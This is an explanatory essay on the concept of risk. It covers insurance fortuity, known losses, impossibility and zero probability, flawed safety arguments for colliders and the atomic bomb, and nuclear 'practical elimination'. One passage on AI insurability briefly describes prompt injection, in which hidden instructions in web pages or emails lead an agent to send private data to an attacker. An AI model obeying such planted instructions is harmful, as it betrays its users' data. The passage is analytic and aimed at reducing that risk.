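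In the formula's terms, the courts had moved from objective chance to probability given somebody's evidence. Cozen and Bennett object that insurers never meant to cover inevitable losses, and that the newer rule "negates the concept of risk taking". This objection seems too strong. If one new house in 200 stands on bad soil and neither buyers nor insurers can tell which, an insurer can price those losses into its premiums just as it does fires. Each of those losses is inevitable, but the insurer is still protecting customers who don't know whether they will suffer one. The objection is stronger when the insurer priced the policy on the assumption that it wouldn't pay for such defects.

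It is also impractical to ask whether a loss was really inevitable, because almost any loss can look that way afterwards. Property Insurance Coverage Law therefore describes a test based on how the parties saw the risk when the insurer issued the policy. Cozen and Bennett describe a lakeside house in Michigan that slid about 80 feet down a bluff. The insurer argued that years of erosion had made the loss inevitable. The jury rejected this argument, and the appeal court agreed that the seawalls might have held if not for unusually heavy rain.

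Courts seldom find that a loss was too certain to insure. In a dispute between Chase Manhattan and its insurers, the insurers argued that Chase knew from the structure of a deal that the borrower could never repay the loan. The judge's decision, on FindLaw, quotes Cozen and Bennett's remark that few cases find a loss too certain to insure, and he thought the case before him supported it.

The statute in the New York State Senate's *Definitions; doing an insurance business* defines a fortuitous event, without using the word "chance", as one that is, or that the parties assume to be, largely beyond the control of either of them. Read literally, this would include a solar eclipse that is certain to cut a solar farm's output for an hour. This requirement protects an insurer against customers who cause their own losses, but a loss that neither party controls can still be certain.

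### Losses that the customer already knows about

A separate rule, the *known loss* doctrine, prevents people from insuring harm that they know has already happened. In the standard example, which The ALI Adviser repeats, a homeowner calls his agent to buy flood cover while water from a burst pipe rises around his ankles. In a Wisconsin case, a woman sought cover for her daughter's car five days after an accident and asked for the policy to start the day before the accident. The court held that there was "simply no risk to insure with respect to that accident".

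A known risk, a phrase that European AI law also uses, is different from a known loss. The woman could have insured the car even if she had known for years that her daughter might crash it. Once she knew that the accident had happened, she could no longer insure against it.

The rule is harder to apply to liability insurance because the damage can be certain even when it's uncertain whether the customer will have to pay for it. The surgeon's injured patient, for example, may never complain. According to The ALI Adviser, some courts refuse cover only if the customer's liability was certain, while others refuse it if she knew that liability was "substantially probable".

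Two American appeal courts disagreed over whether insurance could cover a lawsuit that began before the customer bought the policy. In *Bartholomew v. Appalachian Insurance*, the First Circuit refused cover because the lawsuit had already made the loss a "virtual certainty". In *Stonehenge Engineering v. Employers Insurance of Wausau*, the Fourth Circuit held that an existing lawsuit ruled out cover only if the customer also knew that a judgment against it was substantially certain. The Fourth Circuit's approach fits the three conditions better, because defendants often win.

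Martinez (2013), in *A Unified Theory of Insurance Risk*, says that a person who insures a known loss seeks cover for an event "no longer subject to the rules of probability". He thinks this is unfair when the insurer doesn't know about the loss, because it breaks the bargain between them. Martinez sees no reason to forbid the policy if the insurer knows and still sells it, because the insurer can set its price accordingly.

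Buying insurance after a disaster can make commercial sense. After a fire at the MGM Grand hotel in Las Vegas killed 85 people in 1980, its owners bought additional liability insurance, backdated to before the fire. The fire itself was no longer a risk, but the size and timing of the claims still were, because nobody knew how much the victims would recover or when the insurers would have to pay.

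### From the risk list to the issue list

Project managers often keep one list of risks and another of *issues*, meaning problems that have occurred or are sure to occur. Suppose a bridge builder thinks there is a 30% chance that steel will arrive a month late, which would cost €200,000. She lists this as a risk, sets aside the expected loss of €60,000, and asks someone to keep in touch with the supplier. The supplier then confirms that the steel will be late.

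Treating the delay as a risk would now be a mistake. A reserve of €60,000 may be sensible when it is spread over many uncertain items, most of which won't happen, but the builder needs the full €200,000 for a delay that is certain. She also needs a remedy, such as doing other work first, and somebody to carry it out. Moving the delay to the issue list prompts her to arrange these things.

Tockey similarly calls a harm with a probability of 1 a "problem", for which risk management is useless and only damage control can help. He adds that such a harm has essentially already happened. That is true of the money the builder is going to lose, but it can be dangerous to think of other harms this way. If a flood is certain to arrive tonight, a family can still carry its furniture upstairs and leave the house, so the injuries and most of the damage are not certain.

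Some harms are also certain only if nobody acts. An engineer may say that a pipe will definitely rust through within two years unless the owner replaces it. The leak isn't certain, because the owner may replace the pipe. Likewise, the man in the aeroplane is certain to die if he jumps, but he can stay in his seat. When a manager lists such a harm as an issue, "certain" means certain under the present plan, and the purpose of listing it is to change the plan.

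Listing risks and certain harms separately helps only if somebody reads both lists. If directors see only a report of the company's main risks, a serious problem could disappear from that report on the day it becomes certain.

### Death is certain, but its date isn't

When doctors speak of the risk of death, they mean death within some period or from some cause, much as a fixed-term life policy covers death within its term. *The Calculus of Risk* (2016), a physician's article, explains that a reported "death risk" is the proportion of people who die during a stated period of observation. An example is the proportion who die over five years among men aged 35 to 55 with no history of stroke or heart disease.

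Understanding Uncertainty's *Living dangerously* measures the risk of death in *micromorts*. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, roughly the risk of running a marathon or riding a motorcycle for 40 miles. The article puts the yearly risk for a man of its writer's age at about 7,000 micromorts, or 0.7%, and for a 25-year-old man at 600, but over a long enough period the chance of death is 100% for both.

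*The Calculus of Risk* adds that a patient whom doctors save from one disease will eventually die of something else. The benefit of treating heart disease therefore lies in the extra years and in how well the patient lives them.

Timing matters to life insurers too. A whole-life policy pays whenever the customer dies, so the insurer is certain to pay if the policy stays in force. But at 3% interest, the insurer would need to set aside about €74,400 today to pay €100,000 in ten years, and only about €30,700 to pay it in forty. Cozen and Bennett accordingly describe the loss in life insurance as certain but its timing as uncertain.

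Property insurers don't cover carpet wear in the same way, even though nobody knows exactly when a carpet will wear out. They could sell such a policy, but the date would be fairly predictable and would depend heavily on how the owner treated the carpet. Most people can save for a new one, so they would have little reason to pay somebody else to bear the remaining uncertainty.

### Ten million conversations

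Certainty about a group can also leave uncertainty about each of its members. Suppose that an AI chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming a user in any one conversation, for example by giving wrong medical advice that the user follows. It then holds ten million conversations with ten million different people. If the conversations are independent, the expected number of harmed users is ten, and the probability that at least one is harmed is

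**1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^−10 ≈ 0.99995.**

The chance that the chatbot harms nobody is about 1 in 22,000, so it is practically certain to harm somebody. Yet each user's probability of harm is still one in a million, so each user faces a small risk.

These statements don't conflict, because they describe different outcomes. It is almost certain that somebody will be harmed, but very unlikely that any particular user will be. A person deciding whether to ask the chatbot one question can reasonably use the probability for a single user. A developer deciding whether to release it should consider the ten people who would be injured, and would be wrong to dismiss them because each user's risk is tiny.

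Some cases are almost certain, so the developer should also treat them as an issue, with a budget for compensation and a way for users to report harm. The number of cases is still uncertain. It will probably be between 4 and 16, but there is about a 0.3% chance that it will be 20 or more, so an unusually high number is a risk.

Insurers now have to make similar judgements about AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It puts fortuity, meaning that a loss happens by chance, first among six criteria for whether insurers can cover a loss. The other five are that insurers can estimate its probability and size, losses are independent, the maximum loss is limited, the premium is affordable, and intentional acts and moral hazard are absent.

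They conclude that hallucination, in which an AI model presents false information as fact, meets the criterion of fortuity. Insurers can treat the loss events as "individually random conditional on deployment volume". In the chatbot example, an insurer who knows the number of conversations can expect roughly ten claims without knowing which conversations will cause them. Individual losses can be fortuitous even when some losses across the whole group are almost certain, as with house fires, some of which a large insurer is almost certain to pay for every year.

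Leung and colleagues think the "lethal trifecta" fits the criterion less well. The programmer Simon Willison uses this term for an AI agent that has access to private data, reads material from untrusted sources, and can send messages to the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that get the agent to send him the data. Leung and colleagues say this weakness isn't purely a matter of chance, since it comes from how somebody has set up the agent. They recommend removing one of the three abilities before seeking insurance.

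Their reasoning depends on distinguishing a hazard from a harm. The weakness is a hazard that certainly exists, but the harm requires an attack, which may never come. Repeated attacks can nevertheless make the harm almost certain. Leung and colleagues say that filters reach about 95% accuracy on known patterns of attack. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A company that knew its agent faced hundreds of such attempts would be in much the same position as a homeowner whose pipe is about to burst.

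All these judgements come from public documents. Leung and colleagues coded what insurers say they cover, but had no figures on how often customers claim or how much insurers pay. They therefore relied on reasoning to classify hallucination as fortuitous.

Leung and colleagues see a more serious problem in the dependence of many businesses on a few AI models. They judge that the failure of such a model would still be random, so it meets the criterion of fortuity, but the resulting losses wouldn't be independent. In the chatbot example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that harms users in two of every million conversations, and a 50% chance that it harms nobody. Each user's probability of harm is still one in a million, and the expected number of harmed users is still ten, but the chance that nobody is harmed rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 50%. The insurer can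 no longer plan on roughly ten claims, because it will have either none or about twenty. If thousands of insured businesses use the same flawed model, they will all claim at about the same time. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating in this way.

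## Why is an impossible state not a risk, and how is impossibility shown?

A harm that can't happen isn't a risk under this definition, and neither is one that is sure to happen. Excluding impossible harms seems more natural, because nobody will suffer them. But "impossible" has several meanings, and it is often hard to know whether a harm is impossible or just very unlikely.

### Logical, physical and practical impossibility

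A state is *logically impossible* if its description contradicts itself. Water can't cover the floor of a room that is dry throughout. A state is *physically impossible* if the laws of nature rule it out, given certain facts about the situation. When a dam bursts, a reservoir holding one million cubic metres of water can't release two million, because water doesn't appear from nowhere.

A state is *practically impossible* if the laws of nature allow it but its probability is so small that people can ignore it in their decisions. Suppose a bank protects its records with a key made of 128 random binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. No law of nature prevents a thief from guessing the right key on his first try, but even if he tried a trillion keys every second for a year, his chance of finding it would be about one in ten billion billion.

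When a harm is logically or physically impossible, there is nothing to guard against. Precautions are worth paying for when they make a harm less likely or less severe, and no precaution can lower a chance that is already zero. If the town below the dam builds a wall high enough to hold back two million cubic metres, the part that only the second million could have reached protects nobody. A lucky guess at the bank's key is possible, and a longer key would make it even less likely, but the improvement wouldn't be worth paying for. Article 1054 of Colombia's commercial code excludes only what is "physically" impossible, so on its wording the lucky guess could still be a risk.

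Physical impossibility lasts only as long as the facts behind it. If engineers raise the dam, the reservoir may one day hold two million cubic metres. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson describes a way of making harms impossible that engineers call *inherent safety*. A factory that uses an inflammable material can replace it with one that doesn't burn, or keep it and install fire extinguishers. Engineers prefer to replace it, because as long as the material is there, an unforeseen chain of events may set it alight. Replacing it rules out that fire until somebody brings the old material back.

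Logical impossibility can be hard to recognize. Once a program is finished, logic alone determines whether it ever gives a wrong answer, assuming that the hardware works. If the program is faultless, a wrong answer is logically impossible, but the programmer is sensible to keep testing until she has proved this. The probability calculus can't represent her doubt, since it gives every truth of logic a probability of 1. So even when a harm is logically impossible, only people who know this can reasonably ignore it.

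### A dart and a probability of zero

"Impossible" and "has a probability of 0" don't mean quite the same thing, though it is convenient to treat them as if they did. Suppose a dart with a perfectly sharp tip is equally likely to land on any point of a board. It has to land on some exact point, yet each point must have a probability of 0. If each had a probability of even one in a billion, a billion and one points would have a total probability above 1, and the board has infinitely many points. So every throw produces an event that had a probability of 0.

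By the same reasoning, the dart has a probability of 1 of missing any point we name in advance, although it isn't certain to miss.

Suppose a man will lose €1,000 if the dart lands on the exact centre of the board. His loss is uncertain, and neither certain nor impossible, so it meets all three conditions as worded. But it doesn't satisfy the formula, which requires 0 < P(S | E), because his probability of losing is zero. His expected loss is also zero. He would still have a reason to accept an offer to cancel the bet for free, because he couldn't do worse by accepting and might do better.

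This hardly affects real hazards, because a real harm covers a range of outcomes. A real dart's tip has some width, and nobody can measure where it lands with infinite precision. If the man loses whenever the dart lands within 1 millimetre of the centre of a board with a radius of 225 millimetres, his probability of losing is (1/225)², or about 1 in 50,000. But for the formula to cover the ideal dart, "P(S | E) is above 0" has to become "the evidence E leaves S open".

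### Should every possibility have a positive probability?

Some philosophers would keep the definition and change the probabilities. They accept *regularity*, the rule that a reasonable person gives every possibility a positive probability, however small. The American philosopher David Lewis defended regularity in 1980. He argued that if someone starts by giving a possibility zero probability, and then revises her probabilities only by the usual rule for learning from evidence, she will never believe in that possibility, whatever she observes.

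The British statistician Dennis Lindley called much the same advice *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem,

**odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if S is true / probability of the evidence if S is false).**

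Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in a million probability that a dam has a deep crack. Six independent instruments then give a warning, and each is ten times more likely to do so if the crack exists. Together, the six warnings are a million times more likely if the crack exists. Her odds therefore rise from 1 to 999,999 to 1,000,000 to 999,999, a probability of about one half, and she should probably empty the reservoir. A colleague who started with a probability of zero is still at zero, because zero multiplied by a million is zero. He has to conclude that all six instruments are faulty, and more warnings would not change his mind.

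In real life, the colleague can admit that he was wrong to start at zero and choose a new starting probability, as most people would after the third or fourth warning. But he would no longer be following Bayes' theorem, and he would have no rule for how much evidence should make him abandon zero, so it is easier to start with a very small probability.

The dart is a problem for regularity, though, because we can't give every point on the board a positive probability using ordinary numbers. Lewis and others appealed to *infinitesimals*, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. If each point has an infinitesimal probability, hitting the centre is possible and has a probability above zero.

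In 2007 the British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals don't help. He imagined someone who tosses a fair coin once a second for ever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For that to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and so must every toss from the second onwards. But the tosses from the second onwards are also an endless series of fair tosses, which differs from the whole series only by starting a second later. Its probability of being all heads should therefore be x too. So

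**x = (1/2) × x,**

and the only solution is x = 0. An infinitesimal is no solution, because half of a positive infinitesimal is smaller than the whole. Yet endless heads seem to be possible, just as any other endless sequence is.

Defenders of regularity can reply that the two series have different probabilities, since the whole series requires one more head. This keeps the rule, but it makes the probability of endless heads depend on when the tossing starts, even though the coin and the tosses are alike in every physical respect.

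The philosopher Alan Hájek has a more general objection. Whatever collection of numbers we use for probabilities, even one that includes infinitesimals, someone can describe a set of possibilities too large for all of them to have positive probabilities. Adding more numbers doesn't solve this, because someone can then describe a larger set.

These objections seem strong against regularity as a universal rule, but they all involve infinitely many possibilities. An engineer who lists the ways a dam might fail has a finite list, and she can give each item a positive probability. She should follow Lewis's advice and reserve zero for what her evidence strictly excludes, giving a small probability to the rest.

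### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Cromwell's rule leaves open how small the probability should be. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that readers shouldn't simply adopt this figure, because it depends on the report's argument being sound.

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument is sound. Since A is either true or false, X can happen in two ways, and

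**P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).**

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, so P(X and A) = P(X | A)P(A). Treating the other term in the same way gives

**P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).**

The report supplies only P(X | A). Some invented figures show how much the rest can matter. Suppose P(X | A) is 10⁻⁹, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a probability of 10⁻² if it did. Then

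**P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻² × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁵.**

This is ten thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The answer would barely change if the report had called the catastrophe completely impossible. The first term would then be exactly zero, but the second would still be 10⁻⁵. So a proof of impossibility can be convincing and still leave a positive probability, as Ord and colleagues note. (Developers who argue that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability face the same problem.)

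Extremely small figures are therefore less informative than they look. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were even a one-in-a-trillion chance that his argument was flawed, that chance would add far more than 10⁻⁴⁰ to the probability of disaster, unless disaster were astronomically unlikely even with a flawed argument.

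To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures are only a rough guide. Many errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and physicists may check a report on a possible global catastrophe more carefully than doctors check a table of results. But readers overlook many serious errors, so the retraction rate probably understates them.

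To make the estimate easier, they separate an argument into its *theory*, its *model* and its *calculations*. A model applies a general theory to one case. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. Calculations can also contain errors. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Programmers used a common search routine in Java for nine years before someone found that it failed on very long lists. The argument is sound only if all three parts are. If someone gives the theory a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99%, the whole argument has about a 97.9% chance of being sound.

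A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. Before physicists started an earlier American collider, a study put the probability that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert everything it touches into more of itself. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the study's figure.

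The safety case for that collider had a flaw. One of its main arguments was that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. But if such collisions usually destroyed planets, people would exist only on the planets that survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

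So the experts had missed an important flaw, which supports Ord and colleagues, but after the correction the danger looked no greater than before. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety only returns us to whatever we should have believed without the argument; it isn't evidence of danger. That is why P(X | not A) matters so much and is so hard to estimate. The invented figure of 10⁻² gave about 10⁻⁵, whereas Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ in their example and get about 10⁻⁶.

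They apply the formula to the LHC by asking what probability of disaster would be acceptable. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think assuming this without further argument would be too bold. A physicist might answer that 0.15% is quite high for an event that needs several unlikely things to be true at once, but neither side has data that could settle the matter.

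Extra uncertainty tends to raise a reported probability of 10⁻⁹, because the figure can hardly fall but can rise a great deal. This answers the objection that extra uncertainty could lower the probability as well as raise it. In general it could, and if a report called a harm almost certain, the same reasoning would bring the probability down.

A more worrying objection is that no argument is infallible, so nobody could ever show that anything is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that a separate argument for the same conclusion helps even if it is also fallible. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The main study of black holes at the LHC combined arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, and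 that stable, neutral ones would either take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

The arithmetic holds only if the failures are independent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail needn't be one in a billion, because a single fire or a repeated maintenance mistake could disable them all. Arguments that share a theory or a set of measurements can fail together in the same way.

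### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to ask whether it might destroy the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller reportedly did calculations suggesting that the heat of the explosion might trigger runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Fusion joins atomic nuclei and releases energy when the nuclei are light. If nitrogen nuclei fused near the bomb and heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction might spread around the planet. Teller took this worry to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

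The Americans tested the first bomb in July 1945. In August 1946, three scientists from the project, Teller among them, wrote a report for the Los Alamos laboratory on why this wouldn't happen. It isn't clear whether they used exactly the reasoning that had reassured people before the test.

The report compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons radiate it away. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the scientists lacked measurements, they chose the most dangerous assumption. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

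"Likely" was a careful word, because the margin narrowed as the assumed temperature rose. At the hottest point, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. The scientists added that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures, and that hot air also loses energy in another way, which would widen the margin. But they mentioned a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the formula's terms, their argument made P(X | A) very small, but they admitted that P(not A) was not zero.

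In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory in California, calculated what it would take to ignite a planet. They found that the Earth's oceans could burn if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a 20-million-megaton bomb exploded in them. They concluded that no explosion could set off a reaction that kept spreading in the oceans or atmosphere as they are. Calculating the conditions needed for something to happen is a better way to show that it is impossible, because it also shows how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. If Weaver and Wood had overestimated the necessary deuterium by a factor of two, the oceans would still contain only a tenth of what was needed.

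### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but it produced 15. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

The designers had misjudged the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They expected lithium-6 to take part in the reaction but, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, thought lithium-7 would be essentially inert. But the fast neutrons from fusion can break lithium-7 into pieces, including tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Most of the lithium was lithium-7, so the bomb had far more fuel than its designers had counted. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model. The physicists understood the underlying theory but had left out a reaction that turned out to supply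 most of the energy.

According to the official history, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), two common claims are at least partly wrong: that the yield took everyone by surprise, and that this is why radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands. The scientists running the test had asked the designers for an upper limit on the yield as well as a best estimate. Eleven days before the explosion, the designers sent them a limit as high as 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The organizers' policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the maximum.

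In December 1953 William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on a yield even greater than 15 megatons, a precaution that may have saved lives. He could do this without knowing about lithium-7, because he only had to accept that the best estimate might depend on a mistake.

The fallout forecast failed for a different reason. The night before the test, the commanders discussed the inhabited atoll of Rongelap by name and judged it would be safe. They hadn't sufficiently considered radioactive material falling from the top of the cloud, high in the stratosphere. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because a later test of only 7 megatons produced a cloud of similar size. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and Ristvet at a US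 defence agency, so they weren't disinterested. But their point about the cloud rests on measurements and doesn't flatter the organizers, who had allowed for an error in the yield but had no comparable margin for an error in the fallout forecast.

### "Practically eliminated"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards that many countries use in their own regulations. They require designers to ensure that certain accidents have been *practically eliminated*. Under the IAEA's *Draft Safety Guide DS508* (2022), an accident is practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", extremely unlikely to arise.

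The final version, the IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, applies the term to two kinds of accident. In an early release, people outside the plant need protection but probably won't receive it in time. A large release is too serious for measures limited in time and area, such as a short evacuation of the nearest towns.

The definition treats two different cases as equivalent. If a reactor contains too little radioactive material to cause a large release, such a release is physically impossible, whatever fails. At another plant, a large release may be possible but require several safety systems to fail at once. That release can also count as practically eliminated, but its probability is above zero, so it remains a risk under the formula.

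For an accident that is only extremely unlikely, the words "with a high level of confidence" are as important as the low probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that engineers at one plant use well-tested methods to calculate a yearly accident probability of 10⁻⁷. Their calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the probability is 10⁻⁵. Engineers at a second plant calculate 10⁻⁸ with a new computer model, which has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the probability is 10⁻³. By the formula for flawed arguments, the probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ at the first plant and about 10⁻⁵ at the second, so an accident is about ninety times as likely at the second plant despite its lower calculated figure.

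A regulator who looked only at the calculated figures would choose the wrong plant. The Joint Project's *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023), which comes from a network of European groups critical of nuclear power, says that a plant's owner can't claim practical elimination just because a calculated probability falls below some general limit. These groups have an interest in strict rules, but the arithmetic supports them on this point.

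The word "eliminated" could suggest that nothing remains to be done. To prevent this misreading, the IAEA treats practical elimination as an addition to *defence in depth*, a system of successive safeguards that should be as independent of one another as practicable. The last of the system's five levels consists of emergency plans for the plant and the surrounding area, which would be pointless if every serious release were physically impossible.

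### Arguments from mere possibility

If no argument is infallible, someone can always say that a disaster remains possible and demand that other people prevent it. Hansson objects to such arguments from *mere possibility*, as do sceptics of AI catastrophe. He argues that one can usually invent an equally unsupported possibility on the other side. A new chemical might cause a terrible disease in fifty years, but it might also be the only cure for one, in which case banning it would be disastrous. Without evidence for either possibility, neither gives us a reason to ban the chemical or to allow it.

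Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry about their own formula. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But since there is no plausible way for it to do so, it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it will. The expected losses from dropping the pencil and not dropping it then cancel out, so people are free to do either.

The cancellation isn't exact, because nobody can measure either probability. But even with billions of lives at stake, a possible tiny difference is grounds for acting only if there is some reason to think it favours one side, and in the pencil's case there is none. For the same reason, Hansson's objection applies only when there is equally little reason to believe in either possibility. He accepts that this isn't always so, and he gives more weight to possible dangers when, for example, an action is new, its effects have no clear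 limit in space or time, or it disturbs a complex system that nobody fully understands.

Teller's worry that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere had evidence behind it. Physicists already knew that light nuclei release energy when they fuse, that air is mostly nitrogen, and that the bomb would be extremely hot. The only open question was whether the air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Nobody could have described a comparable way for *not* testing the bomb to ignite the atmosphere. Not building the bomb carried serious dangers, including Germany building one first, but these also had evidence behind them, and people could weigh them against the danger of a fire. A calculation about nitrogen showed that the danger of a fire was negligible, which inventing a rival possibility could not have done.

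## Does a risk include the chance of gain?

Rain tomorrow is neither certain nor impossible, and it would make a farmer with dry fields better off. The formula W(with S) ≠ W(without S) requires only that her welfare would change, so the rain counts as a risk. Few people would call it one, but some widely used professional definitions also count possible gains as risks.

ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what was expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. The Project Management Institute also counts uncertain events with either good or bad effects as risks, and calls the good ones opportunities and the bad ones threats.

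ISO also publishes the main rival definition, in Guide 51, which it issues with the International Electrotechnical Commission for people who write product safety standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* reports that Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines it in almost the same way. Harm here means injury or damage, so a gain can't be a risk.

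The two definitions also differ on harms that are sure to happen. A fully expected loss is not a deviation from the expected, so it isn't a risk under ISO 31000. Guide 51 does not exclude it, because a probability of 1 can be combined with a severity like any other probability.

### Why count gains?

The same uncertainty can often lead to either a gain or a loss. Suppose a bridge builder has to buy steel in six months. There is a 30% chance the price will rise and cost her €200,000 more than she planned, and a 30% chance it will fall and save her the same amount. She can remove both possibilities by agreeing a fixed price today.

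If her list of risks includes only a rise in the price of steel, it will show an expected loss of €60,000. But her expected saving from a fall in price is also €60,000, so on average the steel will cost what she planned. She still needs access to cash in case the price rises, but if she adds €60,000 to her bid for steel and does the same for nineteen similar items, her bid will be €1.2 million too high. She may then lose the job to a competitor who counted the possible savings as well as the possible losses.

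Someone who looks only at losses may also turn down a good bet. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays €30 on heads and costs €10 on tails. Its expected loss, counting only tails, is €5. A person who rejects every bet with an expected loss above €1 will refuse it, although she would gain €10 on average.

These examples show that people should consider gains when they decide, but not that a gain is itself a risk. When people call a risk "worth taking", they usually mean that the possible gain justifies the possible loss, and they can mean this while using "risk" only for the loss.

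### Why count only losses?

In ordinary speech, people don't call the chance of inheriting a house a risk. That alone doesn't make ISO 31000 wrong to count possible gains as risks, since experts may give a common word a technical meaning, as physicists do with "work". But the technical meaning can cause misunderstandings. A director who hears that a project carries "high risk" will probably think that it may go badly, even if the speaker meant only that its results are hard to predict.

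A more serious objection is that the people who gain are often not the people who lose. For example, a factory might be considering a new solvent. The solvent has a 90% chance of saving the owners €500,000, and a 10% chance of saving them nothing and leaking into a well, which would cost the neighbours €2 million. The owners' expected gain is €450,000 and the neighbours' expected loss is €200,000. Together these give an expected gain of €250,000, which makes the solvent look like a good bargain.

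The arrangement isn't a good bargain for the neighbours. With the coin, the same person wins on heads and loses on tails, so she can accept the risk of losing €10 for the chance to win €30. The neighbours could lose but get none of the gain. The owners could pay them enough to make the arrangement worthwhile, but a single total doesn't show whether they have.

ISO 31000 doesn't require anyone to add up gains and losses in this way, and a careful manager can list the savings and the poisoned well separately. But a definition that counts both as risk makes it easier to subtract one from the other without asking who gains and who loses.

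### Two bets with the same variance

The *variance*, the square of the standard deviation, counts gains and losses alike. Like the standard deviation, it is the same for a 1% and a 99% chance of losing €100. Investors who use it can reply that they also look at the average result, which is very different for the two. The following two bets have both the same variance and the same average.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
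|---|---|---|
| 90% chance | Win €10 | Lose €10 |
| 10% chance | Lose €90 | Win €90 |
| Average result | €0 | €0 |
| Variance | 900 | 900 |
| Expected loss, ignoring gains | €9 | €9 |
| Average squared loss, counting gains as zero | 810 | 90 |

For bet A, the variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 90 + 810 = 900. Bet B reverses the signs, but squaring removes them, so its variance is also 900.

Someone who has only €50 can afford to lose bet B but not bet A. Variance doesn't distinguish the two bets, and neither does expected loss, even though it ignores gains. To tell them apart, we need a measure that gives extra weight to large losses, such as the average squared loss. Whether large losses should get extra weight depends on the person. A rich gambler who plays either bet thousands of times has little reason to prefer one to the other.

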